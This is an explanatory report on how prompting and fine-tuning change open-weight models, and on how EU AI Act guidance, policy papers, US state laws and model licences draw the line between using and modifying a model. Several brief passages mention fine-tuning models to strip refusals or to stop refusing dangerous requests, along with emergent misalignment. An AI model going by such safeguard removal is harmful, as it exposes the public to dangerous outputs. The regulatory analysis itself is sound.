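# Fine-tuning and prompting in release rules for open-weight models

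## How prompting and fine-tuning change a model's behaviour

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, whatever the licence. Examples among language models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Someone who has downloaded such a model can change its behaviour mainly by prompting or fine-tuning it. A prompt is the text the model receives as input, and changing it leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning is further training that changes some or all of the weights. Lawmakers, licensors and the companies that test models before release mostly treat fine-tuning as modifying the model and prompting as using it, but several common techniques are hard to classify as one or the other.

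A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these steps:

p(y | s, x; θ) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | s, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here s is the system prompt, a standing instruction that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation; x is the user's input; and θ is the model's weights, about 8 billion numbers in a small current model. Prompting changes s and leaves θ unchanged. Fine-tuning replaces θ with θ + Δθ. Adjusting a setting such as temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token of y from the model's probabilities, changes neither s nor θ.

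The effects of s and θ are not independent, even though the notation separates them, because a prompt's effect depends on how the weights were trained. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to respond to a line in the system prompt that sets reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Changing that one word from low to high raised the larger model's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 50.4% to 92.5% without tools, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

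### Prompts and chat templates

A chat model has no separate channel for instructions. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of models, explains that every chat reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. A chat template builds that sequence by joining a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, with special markers. In the guide's example, the system message is an instruction to a small model, Zephyr-7B, to talk like a pirate. The template puts that message first, then the user's question, then a marker that opens the reply, and the model continues from there in pirate dialect.

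The system prompt is just the first text in the sequence, and any priority the model gives it over later text comes from training. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, when their instructions conflict.

Developers distribute a model's chat template with its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* notes that anyone can read the template on the model's page. The template is a small program that assembles text, so its author can make it insert a standing instruction by default. A release can therefore include a prompt along with the weights.

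Prompts can also include worked examples. In in-context learning, a model picks up a task or pattern from such examples without any weight update. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, compared this with fine-tuning. Its few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 examples, while fine-tuning typically used thousands to hundreds of thousands. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt. The few-shot score was then the best among models that answered without looking anything up, including fine-tuned ones. GPT-3 still performed poorly with few-shot prompts on some other tasks, including some reading-comprehension datasets.

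Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that, within one block of the network, a stretch of prompt has the same effect on a given token as a very simple (rank-1) change to a weight matrix. That change differs from token to token, so the proof does not by itself give a single edit that someone could save in place of the prompt.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

The simplest form of fine-tuning starts with pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The trainer adjusts the weights in many small steps so that the model gives the desired outputs a higher probability. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so the change in the weights, Δθ, contains as many numbers as the weights θ themselves. For a large model, this takes a lot of computation and storage, especially for someone who wants many variants.

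An adapter is the usual way round the expense: a small set of trained weights that someone adds to a frozen model. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. Instead of changing its d × k entries, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and uses

W = W₀ + BA

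where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. On GPT-3, with rank 4 and only two of the attention matrices adapted, the file for one customised version shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred versions would need about 354 GB in total instead of 35 TB.

The owner of an adapter can keep it as a separate file or merge it into the model by computing W once and saving the result. A merged model runs as fast as the original and looks like any other set of weights. Anyone who has A and B can recover W₀ by subtracting BA.

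LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning but mostly does the same job, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025). The lab trained Llama and Qwen models with ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided the adapter covered all the layers, but fell behind once the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, where the trainer rewards good answers rather than supplying them, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. However, the lab judged the match mainly by loss and reward, which measure how well the model does what it was trained on. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the weight matrices and found very different structure after the two kinds of training, so equal scores do not show that two fine-tuned models are the same internally.

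According to *S-LoRA* (2023), people had made hundreds of thousands of adapters for language and image models by 2023. A rule that covers every weight change would therefore apply to a very large number of small files.

### Techniques in between

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg's legal analysis of the EU's AI Act, ranks the ways of customising a model. Prompts are at the bottom, followed by settings such as temperature, retrieval, custom chatbots that combine prompts with retrieval, fine-tuning (including LoRA) and, at the top, distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The ranking is a useful starting point, but it has no place for four techniques that don't fit comfortably under either prompting or fine-tuning.

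- A soft prompt is a set of trained vectors that stands where the vectors for ordinary prompt tokens would stand; a trained prefix does the same at deeper layers. Making one takes training data and computation, as fine-tuning does, yet the model's own weights never move. Hu and colleagues found prefixes hard to train, and noted that they use up room in the input.
- A steering vector is a direction in the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Adding the vector during a run pushes the output towards some trait. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the steered layer as Wh + b + mv, where h is the layer's input, b its bias (a constant the layer always adds), v the vector and m its strength. Adding mv at run time gives the same result as changing b to b + mv, which is a change of weights.
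- Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits each, to save memory. OpenAI released gpt-oss with most of its weights at 4.25 bits, which lets the 117-billion-parameter model fit on a single 80 GB processor.
- Merging combines the weights of several fine-tunes by arithmetic. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) describes a close relative: train one LoRA at each extreme of a style, then interpolate between the two.

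| Technique | What someone stores | Do the weights change? | Who can see or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | Text in the prompt | No | Whoever writes the prompt can read and delete them |
| Retrieval | A document collection; relevant passages enter the prompt | No | Whoever runs the collection can read and edit it |
| Soft prompt or prefix | Trained vectors | No, though making them takes training | Whoever runs the model can drop them; nobody can read them as text |
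| Steering vector | One vector per steered layer, and a strength | No at run time; yes if saved as a bias | Whoever runs the model can switch it off; once saved as a bias it is hard to spot |
| Adapter | Two thin matrices per adapted weight matrix | Not while separate; yes once folded in | Easy to unload as a file; once folded in, removal takes A and B or the original weights |
| Quantisation | A lower-precision copy of the weights | Yes, usually with no aim of changing behaviour | The number format is visible; undoing it takes the original file |
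| Merging | One new set of weights | Yes, without new training | The ingredients are hard to read off; undoing it takes the originals |

Steering vectors and adapters each appear on both sides of the weights column. Apart from rounding, the model behaves the same either way, and the only difference is how someone saves the file.

### One prompt and one adapter, compared

A 500-word system prompt for Llama 3.1 8B is about 3,000 characters, or 3 KB, assuming six characters a word including spaces. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives 3.94 characters per token for English text, so the prompt is about 760 tokens.

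For the adapter, the same report gives 32 layers, a model width of 4,096 and a feed-forward width of 14,336; the keys and values in the attention part are 1,024 wide. A LoRA of rank r adds r × (rows + columns) weights for each matrix it covers. *PLoRA* (2025) lists 8 to 128 as the range of ranks to search, and 16 is a modest choice within it. Covering every matrix in every layer gives:

```
query and output matrices:  2 × (4,096 + 4,096)  = 16,384
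key and value matrices:     2 × (4,096 + 1,024)  = 10,240
feed-forward matrices:      3 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 55,296
one layer at rank 1:                               81,920
32 layers at rank 16:       81,920 × 32 × 16     = 41,943,040 weights
at 2 bytes per weight:                             about 84 MB
```

The adapter has about half of one per cent as many weights as the model's 8.03 billion, and is about 28,000 times the size of the prompt. The same calculation gives a similar result for Qwen3-8B, a newer model of the same class. With the dimensions listed in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), its adapter would have 43.6 million weights and take up 87 MB. A steering vector for one layer of the Llama model is 4,096 numbers, or 8 KB, which is much closer in size to the prompt than to the adapter.

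The system prompt takes up slightly more working memory than the adapter if the server keeps the processed prompt for reuse. The server must store a key and a value for each token at every layer. With 760 tokens, 32 layers and 1,024 numbers in each key and each value, that is about 50 million numbers, or about 100 MB at 2 bytes each.

A prompt also saves less computation than one might expect. By Thinking Machines Lab's count, reading a token takes about one multiply-and-add per weight, and training on it with LoRA takes slightly more than two. Going through 1,000 examples of 500 tokens three times means training on 1.5 million tokens. That takes as much computation as reading the 760-token prompt roughly 4,000 times (2 × 1,500,000 / 760). A busy chatbot that rereads its prompt for every conversation could pass that in a day, although reusing the processed prompt avoids most of this computation.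 At the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta got from each processor when training its largest Llama 3 model, one processor could finish the LoRA job in two minutes. A small job would run less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed it would take twenty minutes. Writing a thousand good examples would probably cost more than the computation.

A prompt is trivial to remove, because whoever runs the model can delete the text and the next conversation starts without it. An adapter stored in its own file is nearly as easy to remove. Removal becomes harder only after someone has merged the adapter into the model's weights and passed the result on, because the recipient may not know there is anything to remove or which original model to go back to.

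### Hosted and downloaded models

On a hosted service, users send text to the developer's servers and never receive the model's weights. The developer can log prompts, filter answers and close accounts. If it also offers fine-tuning, it keeps the training data and the resulting weights on its own machines, where it can inspect or delete them.

Once a model is downloaded, its developer can no longer monitor or control how others fine-tune or prompt that copy. OpenAI says determined attackers could fine-tune its gpt-oss models to bypass refusals or optimise directly for harm, and that it could not then add safeguards or revoke access. It adds that some businesses will have to rebuild the protections included in its hosted service. OpenAI is discussing fine-tuning, but it loses control over prompts too. Whoever runs the downloaded model writes the system message, which OpenAI trained the model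 to rank above all other messages, and OpenAI never sees it. If another company hosts the model for its own customers, that company can monitor use that the original developer can no longer see.

So after release, the developer's ability to monitor use gives no reason to treat prompting and fine-tuning differently. A case for stricter rules on weight changes has to rest on something else, such as what fine-tuning can do that prompting cannot, or how long its effects last and how far they spread. It therefore matters where existing laws, licences and tests draw the line between using a model and modifying it, and whether trained behaviour is deeper than prompted behaviour. It also matters when a system prompt and a fine-tune produce the same behaviour, because a rule that treats them differently would then distinguish only between two ways of storing it.

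## What law and official guidance count as modifying a model

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for a general-purpose AI model fall on its provider, the party that develops the model (or has it developed) and places it on the market under its own name. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which covers most chat models. Someone who downloads such a model and changes it might also become a provider, but the Act's articles don't specify when. The Act comes closest to answering this in two recitals, explanatory passages before the articles, which mention modification and fine-tuning but not prompts. Recital 97 says that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Under recital 109, a provider's duties for a modification or fine-tune are limited to that change, for example adding the new training data to the existing documentation.

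Recital 109 doesn't clearly apply to anyone except the original developer, but Hacker and Holweg argue that it must. The original developer often won't know that someone has fine-tuned its model, and the recital refers to duties along the value chain, which would make little sense if only one company had any. They also give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If only the original developer had duties, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot, since the original developer didn't make it and a chatbot is not a high-risk system under the Act. They accept that only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

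### The one-third rule

For now, the working answer to what counts as modifying a model comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties on providers began to apply. The guidelines call someone who changes a model a "downstream modifier" if they are neither the original provider nor acting on its behalf. A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models.

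Few modifiers could judge that for themselves, so the Commission adds an indicator that is easier to check, which is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic.

The Commission made the threshold relative to treat large and small models alike. Training a model with more parameters on the same data takes more computation, so a fixed number of FLOP would cover modest fine-tunes of large models and miss extensive fine-tunes of small ones. The Commission gives less justification for choosing a third. It expects a model modified with that much computation to be significantly different, and expects the modifier to have used enough new data for the copyright and transparency duties to matter. It concedes that few modifications may currently meet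 the criterion and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

For a model without systemic risk, the indicator includes only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. A system prompt involves none, so it scores zero however much it changes the model's behaviour. The Commission describes fine-tuning as just one way of modifying a model, so other techniques could also qualify, but the indicator is zero for any technique that involves no training.

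The guidelines aren't legally binding, but in practice the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They present the one-third figure as an indicator, with room for case-by-case assessment. The Commission's questions and answers state more bluntly that people who fine-tune become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. That text was unchanged in April 2026. The difference matters for a fine-tune that uses little compute but makes a model much more dangerous. Under the general test of significant change, its maker could be a provider, but the questions and answers imply otherwise. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

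### The rule in numbers

A developer might train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Full training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as processing the token without training. A fairly large fine-tune might use 10 million tokens, or 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each.

```
original training:  6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
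one-third line:     7.2 × 10²³ / 3              = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP
the fine-tune:      6 × 8 billion × 10 million  = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP
fine-tune / line:   4.8 × 10¹⁷ / 2.4 × 10²³     = 0.000002
```

The fine-tune uses two millionths of the compute that would make its author a provider. One processor running at Meta's 400 trillion operations per second would finish it in 20 minutes. Reaching that threshold would take a thousand such processors about a week and require 5 trillion tokens of training data.

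Reaching the threshold with LoRA would take even more data, about 7.5 trillion tokens. Training an adapter takes roughly four operations per parameter per token instead of six, because it doesn't compute updates for the frozen weights. The definition also refers to updates to parameters "in the model", and LoRA leaves the model's own parameters unchanged until someone merges the adapter. It is therefore unclear whether an unmerged adapter counts, though at these sizes the answer makes no practical difference.

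Sometimes a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a third of the threshold for the model's legal category:

- For a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the line is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

The fallback is usually stricter than the ordinary rule, because most models in each category used more than the minimum training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it would lower the threshold by a factor of seven, but the 10-million-token fine-tune would still be about 70,000 times too small to reach it. However, many makers of open-weight models publish the number of parameters and training tokens, which is enough to estimate the training compute, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

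Merging is harder to classify. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the merged models towards the cumulative total, which is the measure it uses for models with systemic risk. Read literally, this rule could make someone a provider if they take a systemic-risk model and merge in weights that took a lot of compute to train, even though the merge itself takes almost no compute and can run on an ordinary workstation. For distillation, by contrast, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count.

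### The same fine-tune by different hands

These thresholds apply only to outsiders. The Commission treats everything the original developer, or anyone acting on its behalf, does to a model after the main training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle, both before and after release. A developer could therefore fine-tune its model using half as much compute as the original training took and still have the same model in law, while an outsider who did the same training would become the provider of a modified one.

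For small fine-tunes, by contrast, the original developer has more duties than an outsider. A developer that releases an open-weight model with systemic risk must keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously. If it later fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of chemistry, those duties cover the new version. An outsider who runs the same training on the same downloaded weights has no duties as a model provider, even though the resulting file could be identical.

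The contrast is weaker for models without systemic risk. A developer is exempt from the documentation duties if it releases such a model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights, architecture and usage information public. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

An outsider whose changes exceed the threshold takes on much heavier duties if the original model has systemic risk. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the documentation need only describe the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary need only cover the new data. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version has systemic risk too. Like the original provider, the modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

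When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's interface, it can be unclear which of them modified the model, because the customer chooses the data but the developer holds the weights. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this. There is little doubt with an open-weight model, because the person who downloaded it controls that copy.

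Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if they place it on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Some internal business uses also count, such as using the model in a process that is essential to a service for customers or that affects people's rights. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals for private use on their own computer is outside these rules, regardless of the method or the amount of compute used.

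### Measuring the change in behaviour

The Commission uses compute as a proxy for whether a model has become significantly different. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study published by the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), examines how to measure that difference directly. It first sorts techniques by whether they change the model. Fine-tuning, unlearning (training a model to forget something), pruning (removing some of its weights) and quantisation all do. Better prompts, worked examples, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work and gives it tools) and steering the model's activations as it runs do not directly modify the underlying model.

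The study's test is whether someone has changed the model or only its input. Some chatbots now remember facts about a user across conversations, and a legal institute has suggested that this could count as the system adapting. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that such a memory changes only the model's input. They allow that it may change the AI system, the product built around the model, but their study does not cover systems.

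Borderline methods are hard to classify. Pacchiardi and colleagues list training soft prompts and prefixes as fine-tuning methods, but by the reasoning they apply to memory, a soft prompt is just another input. They also count BitFit, which trains only the model's bias terms, as fine-tuning, but not steering vectors, even though a steering vector can make the same adjustment as a changed bias.

For changes that do reach the model, the study proposes two measures. The one its authors prefer compares capability profiles. An evaluator estimates the model's level in four broad cognitive domains before and after the change, then adds up the absolute differences, which gives the L1 distance:

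d(original, altered) = Σᵢ | original levelᵢ − altered levelᵢ |

Suppose a fine-tune changes a model's levels from 3, 3, 4 and 2 to 3, 3, 5 and 1.5. The distance is 0 + 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If a later fine-tune raises the third level from 5 to 5.5, the distance from the original grows by 0.5 to 2. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this measure partly because successive changes in the same direction add up, so splitting a large modification into several small ones doesn't hide it. Changes in opposite directions can cancel. If the later fine-tune had instead returned the third level to 4, the distance from the original would have fallen to 0.5.

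The other measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. A score of 1 means the models always choose the same answers with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. The full version of the score uses the probability each model gives to every option, while a simpler version uses only the option each model picks.

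On a test of 100 four-option questions, the original model and the fine-tuned one might each get 80 right. If both are right on 75, each is right alone on five, and they give the same wrong answer on the remaining 15, they agree on 90 questions.

```
expected agreement:  0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653
CAPA:                (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.71
```

CAPA has detected a change that the capability profile could miss entirely, because the L1 distance would be zero if the five questions lost and the five gained were equally difficult. The reverse can also happen, when a model's answers stay the same up to some level of difficulty and improve sharply beyond it.

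Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth, and CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. This preference has a drawback for open-weight models, because training one to stop refusing dangerous requests may barely change its capabilities, and therefore its profile. The researchers acknowledge that a model's propensities, and with them its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring propensities to future work.

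Both measures compare outputs, so either would work equally well on a model with or without a system prompt. A system prompt telling the model to answer every chemistry question wrongly would show up in both the capability profile and CAPA. The study's decision to leave prompts out therefore follows from its definition of a model, not from its measures.

The study sets no threshold for either measure. It treats the choice of threshold as a matter of policy, with no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. It adds that a regulator would want to know how many altered models each possible threshold would catch, but it had no such data.

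They are also cautious about substitutes such as compute, cost and quantity of data. LoRA can produce a given change with less compute than full fine-tuning, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can produce very different changes in behaviour. They recommend that regulators run experiments on the most common methods, varying the size of the modification and measuring the effect, before relying on a substitute. In its guidelines, the Commission bases its one-third figure on an expectation and cites no such experiments.

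The Commission holds those who make large changes to a model responsible partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how those changes will affect systemic risk. That seems to assume the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, but Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for bounding how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

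### Compute and consequence scanning

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule but add a check on risk. They first consider two simpler options. A regulator could treat every fine-tune as substantial until tests showed otherwise, which would suit the Act's focus on risk but burden many small companies that couldn't run the tests. Or it could rely on compute alone. This is simple but misses small fine-tunes with large effects, including emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly and unexpectedly. A compute measure also doesn't cover filters, retrieval or system prompts.

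Hacker and Holweg's compute and consequence scanning test has two steps. The modifier first checks whether the change used more than a third of the original training compute. Whatever the result, the modifier then runs a consequence scan, a structured review of what could go wrong, based on engineers' methods for analysing failures. Exceeding the compute threshold or finding a major new risk normally makes the change substantial and the modifier a provider. If the new risk is systemic, the modifier also takes on the heavier duties for systemic-risk models.

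Under this test, a system prompt is not normally a substantial modification, because it doesn't change the model's weights or architecture, and usually doesn't change its purpose. It becomes substantial if it introduces or amplifies a major risk, for example by instructing the model to produce hate speech, deceive people or violate their privacy. A custom chatbot that poses as a doctor or lawyer without safeguards could also count as a substantial modification.

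Similarly, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data is usually insubstantial, but fine-tuning on a small dataset full of hate speech or skewed demographic data can be substantial at any level of compute. In one of their examples, a model falsely accuses a real person of a crime because its fine-tuning data included news reports of similar accusations. They think a consequence scan should have caught this, since the data contained personal information about real people.

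The test is less even-handed with techniques that leave the weights unchanged. Hacker and Holweg would treat someone who adds retrieval to a model as a model provider only if the consequences could be catastrophic, as with documents from a nuclear regulator. If a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated manual and a worker is hurt, they would leave the matter to tort law, because they place the fault in the system and not in the model. Yet a prompt that produces hate speech or deceptive text can make its author a model provider, although the same objection seems to apply, since the model is unchanged and the fault lies in the prompt.

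Hacker and Holweg based their proposal on the Commission's consultation draft. As they describe it, the draft would also have made a modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if the modification pushed total compute, including the original model's, past 10²⁵ FLOP. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines has no such rule. For example, adding 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. That is above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, but the modification is only 22% of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold.

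### High-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products that people build around models. Systems for uses such as recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement can count as high-risk, and providers of high-risk systems must have them assessed against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification of such a system as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose.

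This definition doesn't refer to weights or compute. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), considers what it might cover. The paper proposes that official guidance should list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risks. The list includes fine-tuning, new tools, looser filters, weaker human oversight and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". The paper is part of a series that received support or input from several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but its author is solely responsible for the conclusions.

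Purpose can matter even when nobody changes the technology. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, using a carefully written prompt template to ask for a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), even though it has trained nothing, because it has changed the system's purpose from general use to recruitment. If the company instead gives the chat system to all its staff, and someone in the personnel department uses it to summarise CVs before ranking candidates by hand, CERRE considers it much less clear whether the company becomes a provider.

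A system can also be changed without prompting or training. For example, a retailer that uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants might change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. This may change the system's risks even though its code and training data stay the same. Whether it is a substantial modification depends largely on what the vendor's original assessment covered. A vendor can therefore avoid some later reassessments by describing a wide range of expected changes at the start.

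Substantially modifying a system has more demanding consequences than an ordinary model modification. The modified system counts as new and needs a fresh assessment, although the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. If someone other than the original provider made the change, they become the provider of the new system. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use, if the original provider specified and assessed the expected changes in advance.

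Official guidance on substantial modification was still pending when CERRE published its paper in June 2026. The high-risk duties are not yet in force. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.

The four approaches treat the same changes differently. In each case below, an outsider makes the change to an ordinary open-weight model and supplies the result commercially in the EU.

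| Change | One-third rule | Pacchiardi and colleagues | Hacker and Holweg | Rules for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on 10 million tokens of machine manuals | Too little compute | Alters the model; no threshold for a new one | Normally insubstantial | Matters only if the product is, or becomes, high-risk |
| Fine-tune on 10 million tokens of hate speech | Too little compute | Alters the model; no threshold for a new one | Substantial | Does not apply to an ordinary chatbot |
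| System prompt demanding hate speech | No training compute | Leaves the model unchanged | Can be substantial | Does not apply to an ordinary chatbot |
| Prompt template that ranks job applicants | No training compute | Leaves the model unchanged | Normally insubstantial | Makes the company a provider of a high-risk system |

Only the high-risk rules, in the last column, are written into the Act's articles. Under those rules, the job-ranking prompt has heavier legal consequences than either fine-tune because it is used in recruitment. The consequences would be the same if the company had fine-tuned a model to rank candidates without a prompt.

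### A wider definition of downstream developer

Some policy researchers count both prompting and fine-tuning as ways of modifying a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a foundation model that another party developed. The definition covers changes to a model's "externals", such as scaffolding, as well as to its weights. The paper's examples of modifications include prompting a model to reason step by step, giving it a web browser and having it choose the best of several candidate answers.

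Their reason is that all these techniques can make a model more capable. They cite a 2023 analysis in which Davidson and colleagues estimated the increase in training compute that would improve benchmark scores as much as each technique did. For most of the techniques it was more than fivefold, and for many more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. That is less than a thirtieth of the Commission's one-third threshold, even though such a fine-tune may improve a model's score on some task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. These gains apply to particular benchmarks, so they don't show that the whole model has become significantly different in the Commission's sense. But they suggest that the compute used for a modification is a poor guide to its effect on any one capability.

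A definition this wide is hard to use in a regulation, as Williams and colleagues recognise. They exclude people who use a model as it is for a specific purpose but list prompting as a modification, and nearly everyone who uses a model for a specific purpose writes prompts. They call their definition intentionally broad and discuss how lawmakers might narrow it. One reason to narrow it is the number of modifications it covers. When they wrote, Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and that count leaves out everyone who had only written a prompt.

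### American statutes

US state laws have focused on the largest models, which they too define mainly by training compute. The most detailed treatment of modification was in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version of such a model would have counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold was 30% of the main one, close to the EU's third, but it did not depend on how much compute the original model had used.

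Below that level, the bill treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original model, and parts of the original developer's responsibility extended to derivatives. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software also counted as derivatives. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing the model to additional data. A broader term, post-training modification, covered changing a model's capabilities by any means, including giving it tools or removing its safeguards. The bill didn't mention prompts, but "any means" could plausibly have included a system prompt that brought out a new capability.

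California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention prompts. Someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model on a small dataset does not become a frontier developer, because that status depends on how much computing power they have used or intend to use. A frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of an existing model, but the law gives no numerical test for "substantially".

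New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million. Its definition covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, but it did not separately count fine-tuning or mention prompts. Amendments that accompanied the governor's approval brought the law closer to California's.

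The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation used about 1/140 of the compute needed to be a frontier model under any of these three texts. Anyone could fine-tune or prompt it in any way without being covered by them.

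## What open-weight licences count as a derivative

Open-weight licences have no compute thresholds and apply to anyone who uses or distributes the model, so a fine-tune far too small to concern the European Commission or California can still create duties for its maker. Most of these duties relate to derivatives, the models or works that people make from the original. Someone who distributes a derivative usually has to pass on notices, a name or limits on use with it. Licensors mostly deal with prompts separately, through an acceptable-use policy that lists prohibited uses of the model.

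### Modified weights and models trained on outputs

The main licences all let people fine-tune a model and share the result. They differ more in how they treat a second model trained on the first model's answers. This second model need not contain any of the original weights.

BigScience (2022), a research collaboration, wrote one of the broadest definitions for its OpenRAIL-M licence. Derivatives include:

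- any modification to the model
- works based on the model
- any other model that someone creates by transferring patterns from the original's weights, parameters, activations or output, so that it performs similarly.

The last item expressly covers training on synthetic data, meaning text that the original model generated. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* has almost the same definition, but adds that outputs are not derivatives. A company can therefore publish answers from a model covered by these terms without treating them as derivatives, but a model it trains on those answers may be a derivative. Google last changed the terms in April 2026, and they still cover Gemma models older than Gemma 4.

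Both definitions depend on the purpose of the training. A chatbot trained to answer questions the way Gemma does is clearly a derivative. A spam filter trained on scam emails that Gemma wrote probably isn't, because nobody means it to perform like Gemma. A system prompt makes this harder to judge because it can make Gemma answer very differently from usual. Neither text specifies whether a model that imitates those answers performs "similarly" to the original.

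Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) uses the term "derivative works" without defining it. Anyone who distributes Llama 4, a derivative work or a product that contains either must supply a copy of the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama 4 or its outputs to create, train, fine-tune or improve an AI model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama". Both rules apply to a distributed fine-tune.

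According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a separate model trained on Llama's outputs must have "Llama" in its name but doesn't need the "Built with Llama" label, since it might not contain any part of Llama. Meta has allowed this kind of training only since Llama 3.1; its licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 restricted it.

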